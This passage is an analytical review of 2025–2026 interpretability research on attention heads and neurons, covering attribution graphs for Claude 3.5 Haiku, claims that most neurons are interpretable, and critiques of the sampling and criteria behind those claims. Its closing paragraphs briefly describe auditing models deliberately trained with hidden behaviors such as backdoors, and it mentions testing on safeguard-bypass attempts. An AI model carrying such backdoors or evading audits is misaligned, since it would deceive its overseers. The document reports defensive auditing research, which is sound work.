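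All ten features were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, so the team concluded that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks. The features of one such head, 10.2, suggested that it both copies digits from earlier in a text and helps complete web addresses. The team checked this without the autoencoder by switching off each head in that layer in turn. Removing head 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks.

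The 90% figure is rough. Ten related features don't prove that a head has only one job, since the eleventh may be about something else. The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. All ten features of head 5.10 track what a passage is about, but the subjects are unrelated, so Krzyzanowski counted it as a head with several jobs. Someone else might call it a general topic head. The team also couldn't interpret every feature. In random samples of 30 per layer, they could interpret 80% on average, but only 60% in one of the later layers.

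*Copy Suppression* shows how much more researchers can learn about a single head, in this case head 10.7 of the same model. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head makes the word less likely, which keeps the model from repeating itself too confidently. The researchers studied the head across the whole range of training text and explained 76.9% of its effect. Studying all 144 heads this way would be a huge project.

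Newer tools make it easy to go straight to promising attention heads. HeadVis, which Anthropic researchers presented in their online Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026, plots a model's heads by various measures. It directs users to heads with extreme values, because these often do something interpretable. This is a sensible way to find a good example, but heads chosen this way are a poor guide to what most heads do.

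### Attribution graphs and the quarter of prompts that worked

Anthropic's best-known work on a large model relies on selected cases. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They built a replacement model that uses 30 million learned features in place of the neurons. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, producing an attribution graph. They pruned this graph and simplified it by manually grouping related features.

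In their introductory example, Claude must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the team tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

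Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

A single solid counterexample is enough to refute the belief that language models write one word at a time without planning ahead. The team had expected Claude to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. But after a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the next line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They had labeled and grouped the features before running such tests, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. A brief look at thousands of random features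 would probably not have revealed this mechanism.

The team found features for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Claude may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features, so this result doesn't establish how often Claude plans its rhymes. The paper also says that Claude "routinely" reasons in several internal steps. Successful cases alone can't establish that, because the method may work best on prompts with a simple chain of steps.

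Selected cases are also weak evidence that something is absent. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of containing some dangerous mechanism, and the method would reveal that mechanism a quarter of the time. If researchers look and find nothing, the probability falls only to about 43%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that a safety audit that found no problems would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

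One way to go beyond single cases is to analyze every prompt in a defined set. Researchers had read the graphs by hand and found circuits much like the Dallas one in several models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labeling of features and does both across a whole dataset of questions about state capitals. Researchers can then count how often the same steps occur, at least for questions of this kind.

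## Do the neuron surveys of 2026 meet the standard?

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata took back the example he and Chris Olah had used in *Zoom In* to introduce superposition. He also reported that most neurons in current language models are understandable after all. Two technical studies followed in November, one from Anthropic and one from Goodfire, the interpretability company that employs Cammarata. All three make claims about neurons in general, so it matters which neurons the researchers examined, who judged them and by what criterion, and what the neurons were compared with.

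### The only superposition circuit

In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found the *Zoom In* circuit, in which a car detector connects to dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says nothing reads that combination of dog neurons. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition, in which later neurons build on earlier ones.

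This was the only such circuit the essay showed and the only one Cammarata ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. A single example can prove that something is possible, but only if researchers have interpreted it correctly. If the old interpretation were right, some later neuron should collect the car signal from the dog neurons and respond to cars. The team could have checked this in 2020. Anyone comparing ten such circuits would probably have noticed that this neuron was missing. The 2020 catalogue didn't help, because it stops before the layers that contain the circuit.

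Cammarata also now thinks that the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars is detecting a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article about the essay. This interpretation again covers only one neuron, but it is easy to test with drawn V shapes, much as Olah's team tested curve detectors with artificial curves. It would also have to account for why cat legs activate the neuron.

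Losing this example does not refute superposition. Gorton found a neuron in the same network that split into two curve features. But those features are related, and Cammarata mainly disputes that networks pack *unrelated* things together. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that language models do use something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, because the need for compression is greatest there and using superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, a model can have clean neurons and superposition at the same time.

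### InceptionV1 with a better architecture

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames problems with the architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. He trained a version with later architectural improvements but the same model size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. Readers can browse the network online.

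Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use the same neurons for unrelated things when they run out of neurons, the small versions should be the hardest to interpret. He found that they were broadly interpretable too. Their neurons covered coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This is better evidence against superposition in this network than the rereading of one circuit, because the two explanations make different predictions about the small versions.

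For comparison, Cammarata retrained the original architecture, and its deep layers were messy again. He then followed the least legible neurons he could find and concluded that they had spread to related subjects, not arbitrary ones. Choosing the hardest cases is the opposite of cherry-picking and one of the things Räuker and colleagues had asked for.

Still, the 99–100% figure applies to the last layer of an image classifier. Neurons there feed directly into the choice between named categories, so they are more likely than neurons in the middle of a language model to have a function that people can name.

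### Ninety percent of neuron poles

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in this kind of model can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

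The 90% figure is the share of poles with one main job, and the share of whole neurons would be lower. If a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job on both sides, and those two jobs may be unrelated. Counting poles is still defensible, since a neuron in InceptionV1 cannot go below zero and so has only one pole.

The essay's opening summary gives the percentages without a sample size. This omission matters less than the choice of criterion, because even 100 randomly chosen poles would be enough to estimate a share of 90% to within about six percentage points. Cammarata says the share depends on how weak an activation one still includes and on what one regards as "one thing". In sets he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but he looked at strong activations and the samples were small. He kept a rough number because early reviewers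 felt lost without one, and he warns against treating it as precise.

Whether a neuron looks polysemantic depends largely on what counts as related. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the remaining cases that look polysemantic. Another neuron detects the Titanic and activates more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. A judge who accepts such chains could probably connect many pairs of subjects that are unrelated in the network.

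Watching a neuron during training can show whether it learned "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" in that order. If it did, the chain is part of the network's history and not a story made up afterwards. Researchers could also measure how lenient their judges are by mixing the top passages of two randomly chosen neurons and asking the judges whether the result has one main job. If they often said yes, the 90% would be weak evidence.

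Earlier scores were far lower. Bricken and colleagues' median neuron scored 0 out of 14. Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 labeling project, says about 1.7% of the neurons in it were interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the increase since then to better tools and modern models. Rerunning the new audit on the old models would show how much each contributed.

Other researchers were skeptical. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim uses "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly, and that Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Potts has a point about the language model percentages, and the essay itself is labeled a "working hypothesis".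 Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. He also promised technical results.

### Descriptions that predict activations

Tigges, Kowal and three colleagues, including Cammarata, reported some of these results in November 2026 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They name three findings that would have counted against neurons as an interpretable basis: that single neurons rarely have identifiable roles, that they activate strongly on inputs no short description could cover, or that descriptions are too vague to predict their activations. Leavitt and Morcos had asked for hypotheses like these, which an experiment can refute.

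The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer divides most of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token. In the first test, they kept only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the selected experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss starts at 2 nats per token, for example, this makes the correct token about 6% less likely on average.

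Tigges and colleagues find that most of a neuron's influence comes from its activations above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd. This partly answers an old objection to neuron labels, that judges usually look only at the strongest activations.

The second test concerns what neurons do. The researchers traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron in a given context and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect, though the researchers report that some are genuinely polysemantic. Grouping by circuits relies less on a judge's sense of what is related than Cammarata's count of jobs does, but the number of modes still depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode.

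For the third test, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model given only a description distinguished passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is fairly easy. If the judge misclassifies about 5% of passages of either kind, and the neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, then in ordinary text the neuron would fire in only about 2% of the passages the judge selects. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about Utah for the Colorado neuron.

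The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model worse, and then replaced the missing activations with ones that another model had predicted token by token from the neuron's description. In the range of strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage, which a description that merely sounds right would not achieve. But the result doesn't show how well the model would work if simulations replaced a whole layer, because the errors of thousands of neurons could add up.

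Using the descriptions, a model also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Like a feature visualization, such a text shows one cause of the neuron's activity but doesn't rule out others.

As a further control, Tigges and colleagues replace single neurons with random directions in the model's activations. A trained model's activations contain a great deal of structure, so a capable agent may find something to say about almost any direction, and neurons are special only if they do better than random directions. The randomized network that Heap and colleagues recommend would be a separate control. Goodfire also published an online atlas where readers can explore neurons.

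### More neurons per token in larger models

The figure of 7.8% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a post by inneratom-ai on the forum LessWrong, examines whether that figure holds across 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study allows the same 2.9% rise in loss and measures how many neurons each model must keep per token.

Larger models need a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises steeply. The same happens in the other three families of dense models, which have no separate experts:

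| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

To predict a single token almost as well as before, the largest Gemma 3 model thus needs nearly as many neurons as GPT-2 XL has in total. Even if all of them had clear labels, nobody could read through the list.

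The post also qualifies the result for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had left each layer's shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share that their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. If all active neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough. The model is still sparse at either figure, but less so than at the headline 7.8%.

Another complication is that the router sorts tokens before they reach an expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent to their expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's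 identity. In the post, inneratom-ai invited criticism from Goodfire and announced a labeling study to test the 90% claim.

This evidence does not show that individual neurons are unclear. It also concerns the model's predictions in general, and explaining one particular behavior may take far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they used neurons to trace circuits from end to end.

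The counts help explain how experts can disagree so widely. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and he thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His estimate is compatible with 90% of poles having a clear main job, because knowing what each part responds to is only a first step toward explaining what hundreds of thousands of parts do together.

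### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Reading that vector should therefore reveal what the neuron contributes.

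They read it with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens is based on how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer. Averaging this effect over many positions in many texts gives a matrix *J* for each layer. If *w* is the neuron's vector and *U* is the matrix that turns the final layer's activations into a score for every token, then the highest scores in *UJw* belong to the tokens that the neuron tends to make more likely.

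One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron makes the same contribution in both cases, but someone who saw only the inputs would call it polysemantic because one is about software and the other about scripture. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

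Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not neurons, and the criterion differs from the one behind the older scores. The John neuron meets this criterion although it is polysemantic in the usual sense, so the finding doesn't contradict the earlier observation that many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. It suggests that such responses matter less than researchers had thought, at least for anyone who wants to know what a neuron does to the output.

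The J-lens may also miss a neuron's second contribution if it belongs to the model's automatic processing. Gurnee and colleagues designed the lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, which they describe as a small set on top of a much larger volume of such processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also found that some text positions add enough noise to corrupt the lens's average. Their improved version fits a separate matrix to each cluster of activations and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. Repeating the count with this version would show how much the 1% depends on the lens.

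Shone and Dunlap also tested the neurons by switching them off. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which fits the older view that facts are spread out. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

### The choice of texts

A survey can include every neuron and still cover very few situations. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an extreme case, pushed each of the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (about 4%), the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus when one neuron was pushed up.

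The library is complete and searchable, and its makers list its weaknesses. They used only one question, and Claude Haiku sorted the replies without a human check. When they reran 580 clear personas under three computing conditions, 536 appeared again. The pushes were also large, up to 1.25 times the typical size of the whole residual stream at that layer. The survey shows how a neuron can change one answer under extreme conditions, which may differ from what it normally does. Equally large pushes in random directions would show how many of the personas depend on the particular neuron.

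testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the same concern about Goodfire's work. One reason to study a model's insides is to anticipate harmful behavior in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail where they matter most. The post suggests testing them on gibberish, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, on system prompts, and on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It also proposes a simple baseline: an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt.

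The post contains no experiment, but research on attention heads gives the concern some support. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that what a head does across all kinds of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. In one earlier study, a head that seemed to continue ordered sequences also copied text, made comparisons and produced acronyms.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also tested neurons on less ordinary material, in safety tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked promising neurons using their top passages, descriptions and J-lens readouts. Selecting neurons is acceptable here because the claim is only that useful neurons exist and that researchers can find them. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers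 trained on labeled examples.

Shone and Dunlap studied models trained to have hidden behaviors, such as backdoors, by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. They used the differences to find the neurons behind the hidden behavior and to build methods that help an auditor discover such behavior from the weights.
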